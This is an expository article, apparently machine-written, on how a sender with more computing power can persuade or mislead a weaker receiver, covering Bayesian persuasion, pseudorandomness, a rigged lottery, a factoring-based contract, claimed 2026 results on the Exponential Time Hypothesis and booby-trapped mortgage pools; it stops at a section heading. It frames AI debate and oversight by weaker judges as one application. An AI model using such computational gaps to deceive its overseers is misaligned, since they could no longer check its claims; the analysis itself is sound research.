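# When the sender can compute more than the receiver: how computational asymmetry gives an advantage in persuasion

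## Persuasion, feasible computation and indistinguishability

In economics, persuasion means that a sender chooses a signal or an argument to influence what a receiver does. Most of the theory assumes that the sender's only advantage is better information. But a sender may also be better at computing. A bank that has assembled a pool of mortgages, or an AI system arguing before a human judge, may be able to do calculations that the other side could not finish in a lifetime. The receiver can then have every relevant fact and still be unable to work out what follows from them.

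Researchers study this situation with tools from two fields. Bayesian persuasion, a branch of economics, deals with what a sender can get a rational receiver to do. Computational complexity theory deals with which calculations are feasible, and cryptography uses the infeasible ones. Researchers have combined the two fields to study, for example, financial products in which the seller has planted bad assets. They have also used them to study debate, a protocol in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a weaker judge rewards the winner.

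### The Kamenica–Gentzkow model

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, asked whether a sender can gain anything from a receiver who is fully rational and knows that the sender is trying to steer her. Their model has an unknown state of the world ω, such as the guilt or innocence of a defendant, and a prior belief μ₀ about it that both parties share. Before learning anything more, the sender chooses a signalling rule π, which assigns to each state a probability distribution over possible signals. The sender also commits to the rule: the receiver knows what it is, and the sender must report truthfully whichever signal s it produces. On seeing s, the receiver works out her posterior belief by Bayes' rule,

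μ(ω | s) = π(s | ω) μ₀(ω) / Σ π(s | ω′) μ₀(ω′),

where the sum in the denominator runs over all possible states ω′. She then takes whatever action is best for her given that belief.

Their running example is a prosecutor facing a courtroom judge. Both initially believe that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge wants the correct verdict, so she convicts when her belief in guilt is 0.5 or more (at exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and is assumed to choose what the sender prefers). The prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the truth. He decides which tests to run and which witnesses to call, and the law requires him to report the full outcome. The judge always acquits if he investigates nothing, and convicts 30 percent of defendants if his investigation always reveals the truth.

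The prosecutor can double that figure without lying. He designs an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of innocent ones. The probability of a "guilty" signal is then 0.3 from guilty defendants plus 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3 from innocent ones, or 0.6 in total. A judge who sees the signal puts the probability of guilt at 0.3/0.6 = 1/2, which is just enough to convict. She therefore convicts 60 percent of defendants, even though she knows that 70 percent are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximise convictions.

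No investigation does better, because the receiver's posterior beliefs must average out to the prior, a property called Bayes plausibility. Multiplying each posterior probability of guilt by the probability of the signal that leads to it gives the probability that the defendant is guilty and that signal appears, so the products sum to the overall probability of guilt, 0.3. If the judge convicts with probability q, her average belief is at least 0.5q, since her belief is at least 0.5 when she convicts and at least 0 when she acquits. Hence 0.5q ≤ 0.3, and q ≤ 0.6. To reach this limit, the judge's belief in guilt must be exactly 0.5 when she convicts and 0 when she acquits, which gives 0.3 = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that Bayes plausibility is the only restriction on a rational receiver's posteriors, so any set of posteriors that averages to the prior can be produced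 by some signalling rule.

Commitment is a strong assumption. Kamenica and Gentzkow defended it by citing cases where an institution enforces it, such as the American rule that prosecutors must disclose evidence favourable to the accused, and the registration of clinical trials before any patient enrols. They also showed that a sender who can commit gains at least as much as in any alternative communication game, so less constrained prosecutors cannot exceed 60 percent either.

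However, reporting each signal truthfully is not enough to secure the commitment. In *Bayesian Persuasion and Cryptography*, a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Azar (2026) considers a bank regulator who announces a randomised rule for publishing stress-test results. If the regulator sees each draw first, it can publish the favourable ones and withhold the rest, so depositors see a biased selection of genuine signals. Azar's remedy is a protocol that delivers the signal to the receiver while hiding it from the sender. Azar proves that any such protocol is equivalent in power to secure two-party computation, a cryptographic technique that lets two parties jointly compute a result without showing each other their inputs. The protocol works only because the sender cannot feasibly uncover the hidden signal. Limits on computation can therefore sometimes hold a sender to a promise,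 although in most of the cases that follow they have the opposite effect.

### The step that the model treats as free

All of this assumes that the receiver can calculate her posterior without effort. Kamenica and Gentzkow say only that she forms it using Bayes' rule. That assumption is harmless with two states, guilty and innocent. But if the state consists of a hundred separate yes-or-no facts, the sum in the denominator of Bayes' rule has 2¹⁰⁰ terms, about 10³⁰, which is too many to add up unless the problem has some structure that offers a shortcut.

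Computer scientists who took up the model mostly studied the sender's computation. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, Dughmi and Xu (2016) asked how hard it is for the sender to find the best signalling rule when the receiver has many actions to choose from. In one natural version, where the payoffs of the actions are independent but follow different distributions, computing the sender's best expected payoff is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. Their receiver simply performs a Bayesian update and picks an action, as the receiver still does in *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026).

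The underlying assumption, which philosophers and logicians call logical omniscience, is that an agent who knows some facts also knows everything that follows from them. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* gives the counterexample of an adversary who cannot factor a large composite number. Under the assumption, anyone who knows the number also knows its factors, but in practice they may have no idea what the factors are. The difficulty also arises outside number theory. *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* (2018) studies agents who repeatedly exchange opinions over a network and update them rationally. It shows that their reasoning is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and no limit on time.

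### Feasible and infeasible calculations

Complexity theorists measure a calculation by how the number of steps grows with the length n of the input. A calculation runs in polynomial time if that number grows at most as a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Theorists use polynomial time as the standard model of feasible computation and count exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, as infeasible.

Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the method taught in school takes about n² steps. Finding the prime factors of the product is much slower. The number of steps the fastest known method takes grows roughly as 2 to the power n^(1/3), according to Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. Much of the cryptography on the internet depends on this gap, but nobody has proved that a fast factoring method doesn't exist. The difficulty of factoring is therefore a hardness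 assumption, which is an unproven claim, used to support some other result, that no efficient algorithm solves a given problem.

Treating polynomial time as the limit of feasible computation is a convention with obvious weak spots. Aaronson points out that an exponential algorithm taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be faster than a polynomial one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps on any input of practical size. He defends the convention because where the line falls rarely depends on details of the machine, and because an efficient procedure that calls another efficient procedure remains efficient. In practice, polynomial-time algorithms have usually turned out to be usable and exponential ones not. Theorems about polynomial-time receivers describe what happens to persuasion as problems grow, so they do not by themselves establish whether a particular contract is too complicated for a particular buyer.

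### Distributions that no feasible test tells apart

Goldreich (2008), in *Pseudorandom Generators*, uses a coin toss to show that randomness is relative to the observer's information and computing resources. Alice tosses a coin and Bob must call it while it is in the air. With the naked eye, he is right half the time. If he has instruments that record the coin's motion exactly but no time to process the readings, he is still right half the time, even though the readings determine the answer. If he connects the instruments to a fast enough computer, he may do much better with the same information.

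The formal version uses a test D, which is any polynomial-time procedure, possibly with coin tosses of its own, that reads a sample and outputs 1 or 0. Let X and Y be two distributions over strings whose length grows with n. The test's advantage is

|Pr[D(X)=1] − Pr[D(Y)=1]|,

the difference between how often D outputs 1 on samples from X and how often it does so on samples from Y. An advantage of 0 means that its verdict carries no information about where the sample came from. An advantage is negligible if, for every polynomial p, it falls below 1/p(n) once n is large enough. Thus 2⁻ⁿ is negligible and 1/n¹⁰ is not. Theorists chose this threshold because it survives repetition: an event of negligible probability remains negligibly likely after any polynomial number of attempts. X and Y are computationally indistinguishable if every polynomial-time test has only a negligible advantage.

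A receiver who uses a feasible procedure to decide whether to buy is herself a test, with output 1 if she buys. If X and Y are indistinguishable, she buys almost equally often under both, whichever feasible procedure she uses. Azar uses this argument to show that replacing an ideal signal with a cryptographic imitation leaves both parties' expected payoffs practically unchanged, since any noticeable difference in payoff would itself serve as a test. Watching the sender for longer does not help her either if both distributions can be produced efficiently, because, as Goldreich notes, indistinguishability on one sample then carries over to any polynomial number of independent samples.

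The standard example of such a pair comes from a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic polynomial-time procedure that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that is computationally indistinguishable from a truly random one. If the seed has 100 bits and the output has 200, the generator can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible strings, a tiny fraction. An observer with unlimited computation could run the generator on every seed, list the results, and check whether a given string is on the list. If she initially thought the string was equally likely to be pseudorandom or random, she would end up certain or almost certain which it was. At a billion billion seeds a second, making the list would take about 40,000 years. An observer with neither that much time nor a better method would still put the probability at one half.

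### Why a deceiver needs hardness on average

Much of complexity theory concerns worst-case hardness, which means that every efficient algorithm fails on at least some inputs, though these may be rare or strange. The PSPACE-hardness of reasoning in opinion networks is a worst-case result, so most real networks could still be easy to reason about. To mislead a receiver, a sender must be able to produce an input on which the receiver fails with high probability. This requires average-case hardness, which means that efficient algorithms fail on nearly all inputs drawn from some distribution that the sender can sample.

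Factoring illustrates the difference. Half of all whole numbers are even, so it is often easy to find a factor of a number picked at random. Factoring the product of two large random primes is hard, as far as anyone knows. But a sender who picks the primes and multiplies them knows the factors without having to find them. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on average, and Goldreich reports the theorem that pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. The definition of indistinguishability also concerns the average case, since it takes probabilities over random draws from X and Y.

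Average-case hardness is also a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. If pseudorandom generators exist, then P ≠ NP, meaning that some puzzles whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. Aaronson notes that nobody knows whether the converse holds. So a sender's advantage that rests on a pseudorandom generator could in principle fail even if P ≠ NP.

The assumptions needed depend on how much the sender can compute. For an efficient sender, we have to assume that one-way functions exist. Goldreich cites a proof that some slow generators fool every feasible test, so no assumption is needed if the sender can run for an astronomically long time. An argument about a bank with ordinary computers therefore needs an assumption that an argument about a sender of unlimited power does not, even when the receiver's position looks the same.

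### Completeness, soundness and the sender's gain

In some cases the sender offers a proof or an argument instead of a random signal, and the receiver has to accept or reject a claim. The literature on debate calls the limited receiver the judge, and complexity theory calls it the verifier. Completeness means that a party defending a true claim can win, which rules out a judge who rejects everything. Soundness means that a party defending a false claim cannot win, except with small probability, which rules out a judge who accepts everything.

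For signals, the prosecutor example again shows how much the sender gains from a computational advantage. Suppose the law requires the prosecutor to hand over a complete file, which contains enough information to determine whether the defendant is guilty. A judge who can work through the file convicts 30 percent of defendants, all of them guilty. Now suppose that determining guilt from the file requires an infeasible calculation, so that the files of guilty and innocent defendants are computationally indistinguishable, and that the prosecutor attaches a one-word summary drawn by the 3/7 rule. The judge can learn only from the summary, and she convicts 60 percent. The prosecutor has fully complied with the disclosure law and gained 30 percentage points, which he would lose if the judge could finish the calculation.

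Even so, the prosecutor cannot get the judge to convict more than 60 percent of defendants if she is right at least as often as a judge who acquits everybody. That judge is right 70 percent of the time. To match that rate, ours must convict at least as many guilty defendants as innocent ones, and only 30 percent of defendants are guilty. If she convicted more than 60 percent, she would have done better to ignore the evidence. A computational gap can therefore defeat a disclosure rule without raising the limit set by Bayes plausibility. If the receiver trusts her own reading too much, the gap can also let the sender exceed that limit. In both cases, the question is what the sender gains that a receiver with unlimited computation would deny him.

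## Disclosures that contain the answer but cannot be read

Suppose a regulator licenses a lottery, and the law requires the operator to publish the 200 bits that determined last year's draws. In the good state, the lottery is honest, and the bits come from a physical source of randomness that makes every 200-bit string equally likely. In the bad state, the operator generated the bits by running a pseudorandom generator on a secret 100-bit seed, and an accomplice who had the seed knew every draw in advance. The regulator knows these are the two possibilities and which generator a rigged lottery would use, but she does not know whether there is a seed or what it is. She renews the licence if she puts the probability that the lottery is honest at 0.5 or more, and the operator wants a renewal in either state.

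A regulator with unlimited computation can compare the published string with the generator's output on every seed, so she can tell from the record whether the sender was honest. If the prior probability of honesty is 0.6, she renews 60 percent of the time and is almost never wrong.

Now limit the regulator to polynomial time. Let a be the probability that her procedure renews an honest operator and b the probability that it renews a rigged one. Whatever efficient procedure she picks, a and b differ by a negligible amount, since otherwise the procedure would tell pseudorandom strings from random ones. (Strictly, this is a statement about seeds of growing length, and 100 bits is only an illustration.) Her share of correct decisions is

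0.6a + 0.4(1 − b) ≈ 0.4 + 0.2a,

which is largest at a = 1. She can do no better than renew every licence without looking at the record, and she is then wrong 40 percent of the time.

With a prior of 0.3, the same calculation gives 0.3a + 0.7(1 − b) ≈ 0.7 − 0.4a, which is largest at a = 0. She therefore never renews, and honest operators lose their licences too. In both cases she acts as if the operator had published nothing, so the unreadable disclosure doesn't help him. To get any renewals at a prior of 0.3, he would have to add something she can read, as the prosecutor did with his one-word summary. The renewal rates, next to the highest rates that an operator with full commitment power could achieve in the Kamenica–Gentzkow model, are as follows.

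| Prior probability of honesty | Readable record | Unreadable record | Full commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 100% | 100% |

The regulator cannot easily solve this problem by demanding proof of honesty. A dishonest operator could quickly prove his guilt by publishing the seed, but he has no reason to do so. An honest operator would have to show that none of the 2¹⁰⁰ seeds produces his string, and in general he has no equally short proof of that.

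### The limit on what hardness can gain

If the regulator knows the operator's rule and responds to it as well as any efficient procedure could, the operator cannot raise the renewal rate above the figure in the last column of the table by using hard problems more cleverly. This claim is derived from the definitions and is not a published theorem.

Let the sender use any signalling rule at all, with unlimited computation behind it. The receiver chooses from a fixed, finite set of actions and gets a payoff u(a, ω) from action a in state ω. She runs an efficient procedure that reads the signal and outputs an action. Write P(ω, a) for the probability that the state is ω and her procedure outputs a. Now relabel her actions: whenever the procedure would have output a, she does a′ instead. This adds one line to the program, so the relabelled procedure is efficient too. If the original was the best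 efficient procedure, the change cannot have helped her, and so for every pair of actions a and a′

Σ P(ω, a) [u(a, ω) − u(a′, ω)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the states ω. Economists call this the obedience condition. Suppose that the sender dropped his hard problem and simply recommended an action, choosing each recommendation with the same probabilities in each state as before. A receiver with unlimited computation would follow the recommendation, because the inequality means that no other action does better on average once she has heard it. The outcome would be the same. Anything that a sender can get from a receiver who cannot read his signal, he could therefore also get from an unlimited receiver by committing to a plain recommendation rule.

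There may be no best efficient procedure, because a slower one that still runs in polynomial time may always do slightly better. But it is enough that no relabelling improves her payoff by more than a negligible ε. For the regulator with a prior of 0.3, the limit is then the prosecutor's 60 percent plus at most ε.

The receiver only needs to know how her decisions turn out on average for the argument to apply, even if she cannot understand the signal. A regulator who learns that most of the operators she renewed were crooked can see that she should have refused them. The limit should therefore be reasonably reliable where the same decision recurs and the truth comes out soon afterwards. It is much less reliable for a one-off purchase, or for an asset whose quality only shows ten years later.

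Computational hardness helps the sender when something else keeps him below the full-commitment optimum. A disclosure law does this to the lottery operator with a prior of 0.6, and the unreadable record raises his renewals from 60 percent back to 100. A lack of commitment power can also do it. Suppose the prior is 0.3 and the operator promises to draw a report by the prosecutor's rule, but can privately redraw until the report is favourable. He then always sends the report "honest", the regulator ignores it, and he gets no renewals. If a protocol like Azar's delivers each draw before he can see it, the report is informative again and she renews 60 percent. The operator gains in this case because he cannot do the calculation that would show him the draw early.

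In the remaining case, the receiver is wrong about the sender's rule. The obedience condition then need not hold, because her procedure is the best response to a rule the sender is not using.

### A contract that pays on a hidden factor

A seller offers a contract that prints a 1,000-digit number N, the product of two primes of about 500 digits each. On a fixed date it pays ten dollars times the last digit of the smaller prime. The contract contains all the information needed to determine the payment, because N has only one prime factorisation. It is also easy to enforce, because the seller names the two primes on the payment date and anyone with a laptop can confirm that they are prime and multiply to N. But a buyer who wants to know the payment beforehand has to factor N. The number field sieve, long the fastest known method, would need about 10⁴³ steps, which would take about 300 million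 billion years at a billion billion steps a second.

Large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, about equally often. The buyer cannot infer the smaller prime's last digit from the last digit of N. If N ends in 1, for example, the two primes may end in 1 and 1, 3 and 7, 7 and 3, or 9 and 9. A buyer who believes that the seller picked the primes at random values the contract at 10 × (1 + 3 + 7 + 9)/4 = 50 dollars. But the seller made N by multiplying the primes, so he can always pick a smaller prime that ends in 1 and owe 10 dollars. He makes up to 40 dollars on each contract because the buyer is wrong about how he chose the primes.

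If the seller does draw the primes at random but looks at them before deciding which contracts to offer, a warier buyer pays much less. At a price of 50 dollars, the seller offers only contracts worth 10 or 30, which average 20. At 20 dollars, he offers only those worth 10. A buyer who thinks this through pays no more than 10 dollars for any of them. A seller whose prime ends in 9 can get a better price by revealing the factor, an option the honest lottery operator did not have, but then the buyer knows as much as he does.

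The contract assumes that the last digit of a factor is hard to guess, which doesn't follow from the usual assumption that the whole factor is hard to find. A careful seller could avoid this extra assumption by using a theorem that Goldreich and Levin proved in 1989. It implies that if a factor is hard to find, it is also hard to guess whether a random selection of its binary digits contains an odd number of ones. The contract could list such a selection and pay 100 dollars if the number of ones is odd. No efficient buyer could then predict the payment, as long as factoring such numbers is hard on average and the seller followed the random procedure.

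### How general the difficulty is

The lottery record is a single signalling rule, designed to be unreadable. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) asks how well a computationally limited receiver can do with signalling rules in general. The model has a small, fixed set of states and actions, and the prior and payoffs are also fixed. The receiver gets the signal, which is a string, and a complete description of the circuit that generates it from the state and some random bits. She must choose an action in time polynomial in the combined length of the string and the circuit description. She therefore knows the sender's rule exactly, and any difficulty she has comes from working out what the signal implies.

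Liu first considers a receiver who must always choose the best action. If P ≠ PP (a weaker assumption than P ≠ NP), a single efficient procedure can do this for every signalling process if and only if some action is best in every state, in which case she needs no signal. PP is a class of problems that includes deciding whether more than half of all possible inputs satisfy a given logical formula. To see why the result holds, suppose a process evaluates a formula on a random input, then emits a certain signal at rates that would move the regulator's belief in honesty to 0.49 if the formula is false and to 0.51 if it is true. When she sees the signal, her belief should be 0.49 + 0.02z, where z is the fraction of inputs that satisfy the formula. To know whether her belief should be above 0.5, she has to know whether z is more than a half.

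This is an obstacle to exact rationality but little threat to the regulator, because when her belief is that close to 0.5 she loses almost nothing by choosing wrongly. Liu therefore relaxes the requirement, so that after every signal she need only get a fraction c of the best available payoff. If the regulator gets 2 for a correct decision and 1 for a wrong one, any fixed decision guarantees her half of the best payoff. Liu proves that, if P ≠ NP, no efficient deterministic procedure can guarantee a larger fraction after every signal. Tossing a coin raises the guarantee to three quarters in expectation, and doing better than that is also intractable under the similar assumption RP ≠ NP. These two results and the one about exact choice hold even for processes that can emit only two different signals.

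However, the hard signal in such a construction may be very rare, and a sender gains little from a rare signal. The result most relevant to persuasion concerns the receiver's average payoff over all signals. The benchmark is the payoff from the best fixed action divided by the payoff from knowing the state. With a prior of 0.6, the regulator gets 1.6 by always renewing and 2 with full knowledge, so the benchmark is 0.8. If BPP ≠ SZK, no efficient procedure can guarantee more than 80 percent of the best average payoff for every signalling process, even if the procedure may use randomness and may fail with some fixed probability below one. The assumption means that randomised polynomial-time algorithms cannot solve every problem in the class SZK. A representative problem is to decide whether two sampling programs produce nearly the same distribution or almost entirely different ones. Liu notes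 that BPP ≠ SZK is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, and that several cryptosystems depend on the hardness of problems in SZK.

The last result depends on a very large number of possible signals. If there are only K, the receiver can run the published process many times for each state, count how often each signal appears, and act on the counts. Liu shows that the number of runs she needs grows only in proportion to K. If the lottery operator had to publish one of ten grades instead of 200 bits, then by Liu's bound about 8,000 simulated grades per state would be enough to give the regulator a 99 percent chance of finding a policy that earns at least 95 percent of the best average payoff. Simulation would not help with the 200-bit record, because she would almost never see the same string twice.

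These results concern the worst case. Liu shows that no efficient procedure can handle every process, but notes that many particular processes may be easy. The theorems also don't show that a sender could find the hard ones. The pseudorandom record is produced by a process that is hard on nearly every draw and takes the sender little computation to run, but this result needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Liu also leaves open whether a sender could create the difficulty just by rewriting the description of a process, without changing any probabilities. The lottery example doesn't settle this, because a pseudorandom record is a different signal from a plain label of "honest" or "rigged", even though a regulator with unlimited computing power learns practically the same from both.

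### The standing of the assumptions

An efficient operator can produce an unreadable record only if one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved. The main evidence for them is that cryptographers have tried for decades to invert the leading candidates in polynomial time and failed. The lottery operator needs only one such function. A fast factoring method would ruin the factoring contract, but he could switch to another generator. A sender whose signal has to look like an ordinary commercial document has less choice. For example, the best-known result on mortgage pools relies on the specific assumption that dense subgraphs are hard to find.

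In October 2026 two preprints cast doubt on a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions that each involve at most three of the variables. The hypothesis is that, for some constant c > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(cn) steps. The preprints are OpenAI's *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* and *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, which lists "Claude (Anthropic)" as its author. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) cites both and describes the results as still under review.

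Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that, according to OpenAI, its model found the proof on 16 October and the company checked it a day later in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT agreed to lead an outside review, but wrote that nobody should take their involvement as certification. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reported that the Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound than the preprint, but one that is still strong enough to refute the hypothesis. Anthropic also released Lean files. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports that the complexity theorist Stefan Szeider expected OpenAI's proof to survive, but noted that people still have to check that the statement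 in Lean matches the claim in the paper.

Specialists writing in November differed in how firmly they stated the refutation. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, treat the hypothesis as refuted, while Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, writes "if the reported bounds hold". In early December, Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) still described both results as claims. The refutation looks likely to stand, but none of these accounts gives an outcome for the outside review.

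Even if both proofs are correct, 3-SAT is still far from having a polynomial-time algorithm. Brunner and colleagues give the running time as 2 to the power O(n log log n/√log n). The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to qualify as 2^o(n). With a million variables, logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constant set to 1, the exponent is about 967,000, compared with 1,000,000 for trying every assignment and about 60 for a cubic algorithm. The new results are consistent with an older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which says that no algorithm can reduce the exponent even to a power such as n^0.99. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type would not beat existing ones on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

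The regulator would gain even less. To use a 3-SAT algorithm on the lottery record, she has to translate "some seed produces this string" into a list of conditions, and the usual translation needs a variable for each elementary step of the generator. If the generator takes n² steps on an n-bit seed, the translation has about n² variables, and the new algorithm is slower than trying all 2ⁿ seeds. Much smaller increases in the number of variables are enough to remove the gain. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) observes that for several graph problems the natural translation uses about n log n variables, and that the claimed bounds then no longer give subexponential time. Strassle (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, extends the speed-up to every problem whose solutions are easy to check. But if checking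 takes t steps, the bound on the time to find a solution is 2 to the power O(t log log t/√log t), which is also far from polynomial.

Cryptographers have long relied on factoring even though it has a subexponential attack. A sender who faces such an attack uses longer numbers. If the best attack on an n-bit seed takes 2 to the power n^(1/3) steps, the receiver needs 2¹⁰⁰ steps to attack a seed of a million bits. An attack that took n³ steps would need about a trillionth as many. The definition of a one-way function rules out only polynomial-time attacks, so a 2^o(n) algorithm can be correct without refuting the one-way function assumption.

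The more direct threat is to particular functions. Guan and colleagues also cite a preprint of 28 October that builds on the 3-SAT results to claim a subexponential algorithm for the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm, a problem on which much current encryption depends. They argue from this that AI oversight should not rest on cryptographic assumptions. Tamindir relates that Williams asked OpenAI early on whether its result broke any encryption, and that the company had checked and was reasonably confident it did not. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic also published claimed proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), such a proof would not automatically give P ≠ NP, and the existence of one-way functions is a stronger claim still.

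## Mortgage pools with hidden bad assets

Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012), in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, argue that a seller can get a similar advantage from an ordinary financial product as from an obviously unusual contract on the factors of a 1,000-digit number. Their example is the collateralised debt obligation (CDO), which was popular before the 2008 crash and pays investors from a pool of loans, such as mortgages. In their model, which dates from October 2009, the seller knows which loans are bad and decides which pools to put them in. Buyers can see exactly which loans every pool contains, but they cannot tell whether the seller has arranged them to the buyers' disadvantage, as long as a certain problem about random graphs is as hard as it appears to be.

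Pooling mortgages can protect buyers from a seller's inside knowledge. Suppose a bank pools 100 mortgages, each of which pays $1 million or nothing, and sells the right to the first $80 million that comes in, called the senior tranche. The bank keeps the rest, the junior tranche, and so takes the first losses. If the bank knows that each borrower has a 15 percent chance of defaulting and the buyer believes it is 10 percent, the whole pool is worth $5 million less than the buyer thinks. But the senior tranche is worth only about $150,000 less if the defaults are independent, because it loses money only when more than 20 borrowers default. The economist Peter DeMarzo proved in 2005 that, in a model of this kind, selling such a tranche is the best way for an informed seller to raise cash. But his seller has only one pool, while a bank that sells thousands of pools can choose which ones to put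 the bad loans in.

### How a few bad mortgages sink a pool

The seller in the model has N classes of mortgages, with C mortgages in each. A class might be loans made in New Jersey to borrowers with similar credit scores. In a good class, each mortgage defaults with probability 1/2 and otherwise pays 1/C, so the class pays 1/2 on average. In a bad class, every mortgage defaults. Buyers know that the number of bad classes is between 0 and 2n, with every number equally likely. Only the seller knows how many classes are bad and which ones. He divides the mortgages into M pools, so that MD = NC, where each pool has D mortgages, each from a different class.

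Each pool backs a simplified security, the binary CDO, which pays a fixed sum unless defaults in the pool exceed a set number, in which case it pays nothing. In one example, N = 10,000 classes of 100 mortgages are divided into M = 1,000 pools of D = 1,000 mortgages. A pool with no bad mortgages has 500 defaults on average, with a standard deviation of √D/2, or about 16. If the security fails at more than 547 defaults, three standard deviations above the average, a security backed by such a pool fails about once in 740 times.

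An ordinary mortgage in the pool defaults half the time and a bad one always defaults, so each bad mortgage adds half a default to the average number of defaults. Moving that average by one standard deviation takes only √D bad mortgages, or about 32 in a pool of 1,000. With 95 bad mortgages the average reaches the limit of 547, and with 190 it is 595 and the security fails more than 99.9 percent of the time. A shorter version of the paper in *Communications of the ACM* compares this to an election in which voters choose at random. A bloc of about √D voters has a good chance of deciding an election with D voters, because the random votes nearly cancel out.

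Suppose 200 of the 10,000 classes are bad, which makes 20,000 bad mortgages. If the seller spreads them evenly, each pool gets 20 and the chance of failure rises to about 0.8 percent, so about eight of the 1,000 securities fail. If he puts 190 in each of 105 pools, nearly all 105 fail. The first few bad mortgages in a pool do little harm, and once a pool is sure to fail, adding more does no further harm. Arora and colleagues show that the seller does best by giving each pool either no bad mortgages or a small multiple of √D.

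The buyers can lose more than the bad mortgages would have paid. If the 200 bad classes had been good, they would have paid 100 units in total. Each security promises about 4.5 units, so the failure of 105 of them costs buyers about 475. The difference goes to the seller, who keeps the payments from the roughly 400 mortgages in each failed pool that still pay.

A buyer can picture the portfolio as two rows of dots, one for the pools and one for the classes, with a line joining a pool to a class whenever the pool contains a mortgage from it. This bipartite graph is public in the model. If the seller fills each pool at random, a pool has about 20 lines to any given set of 200 classes. In the rigged portfolio, 105 pools each have 190 lines to the same 200 classes. The seller has planted a dense subgraph, which Arora and colleagues call a booby trap. It is a group of pools and a group of classes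 with far more lines between them than chance would produce.

### Lemon cost and the cost of complexity

The measure of harm in the model comes from George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars. Suppose a working car is worth $1,000 to buyers, but a fifth of the cars on sale are worthless "lemons" that look just as good. Buyers will pay at most $800. The owner of a working car will sell at that price only if he values it at least $200 less than a buyer would, perhaps because he is moving abroad, and this $200 is called the lemon cost.

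For a portfolio of securities, Arora and colleagues define the lemon cost as

Δ = (expected payoff with no bad classes) − (expected payoff with 2n bad classes, placed to do the most damage).

If the seller sells the mortgages unpooled, the lemon cost is n, because each of the 2n classes loses 1/2. The cost of complexity is the largest amount by which the average lemon cost can increase when portfolios filled at random are replaced with portfolios constructed some other way that no feasible test can tell from random ones.

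The table gives their results, with the values for N = 10,000 and M = D = 1,000. It leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. A tranched CDO works like the senior tranche described above, and a CDO² is a CDO whose pool consists of other CDOs.

| Product | Buyer can rule out planting | Buyer cannot rule out planting |
|---|---|---|
| Unpooled mortgages | n | n |
| Binary CDO | n·N/(M√D) = 0.32n | n·√(N/M) = 3.2n |
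| Tranched CDO | n·N/(MD) = 0.01n | n·√(N/(MD)) = 0.1n |
| Binary CDO² | close to 0 | N/4 = 2,500 |
| Tranched CDO² | close to 0 | n·√(N/(MD)) = 0.1n |

The lemon cost for the binary CDO is the number of pools the seller can sink times the value of each pool, which is about N/M. Even a random portfolio has some accidental clusters, but a group of about n classes can be heavily over-represented in at most about n/√D pools, so the cost is n/√D × N/M = 10n/31.6, or 0.32n. A seller who plants a cluster deliberately can sink about n√(M/N) pools before the known detection methods start to work, which raises the cost to n√(M/N) × N/M = n√(N/M), or 3.2n. Pooling therefore cuts the lemon cost by two thirds if the buyer can rule out planting, and more than triples it if she can't.

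Ordinary tranching does much better, since each default takes at most one mortgage's payment from the senior tranche and the cost can never exceed n. The binary CDO², which does worst, promises N/4 in total but pays nothing if more than a certain number of its inner CDOs fail. The seller sets that number halfway between the expected number of failures in a random portfolio and in a rigged one. With enough pools, the random version then almost never fails and the rigged one almost always does.

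For the example in the table, Arora and colleagues' own conditions do not support their claim that most of these effects are already significant at sizes in the thousands. To escape the known tests, the seller must keep (md²/n)² far below MD²/N, where m is the number of rigged pools and d is the number of bad mortgages he plants in each. If d is 190, about 6√D, then m must be well below n√(M/N)/36, which is less than one pool when n = 100.

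If the seller rigged 32 pools, the buyer could find them simply by comparing every pair of pools, which takes about half a million comparisons. Two honest pools have about 100 classes in common, give or take 9, while two rigged pools would have about 250. The 3.2n in the table therefore shows how the cost grows in very large markets, but does not estimate the cost a seller of 1,000 pools could have imposed without being caught.

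### Checking before and after the defaults

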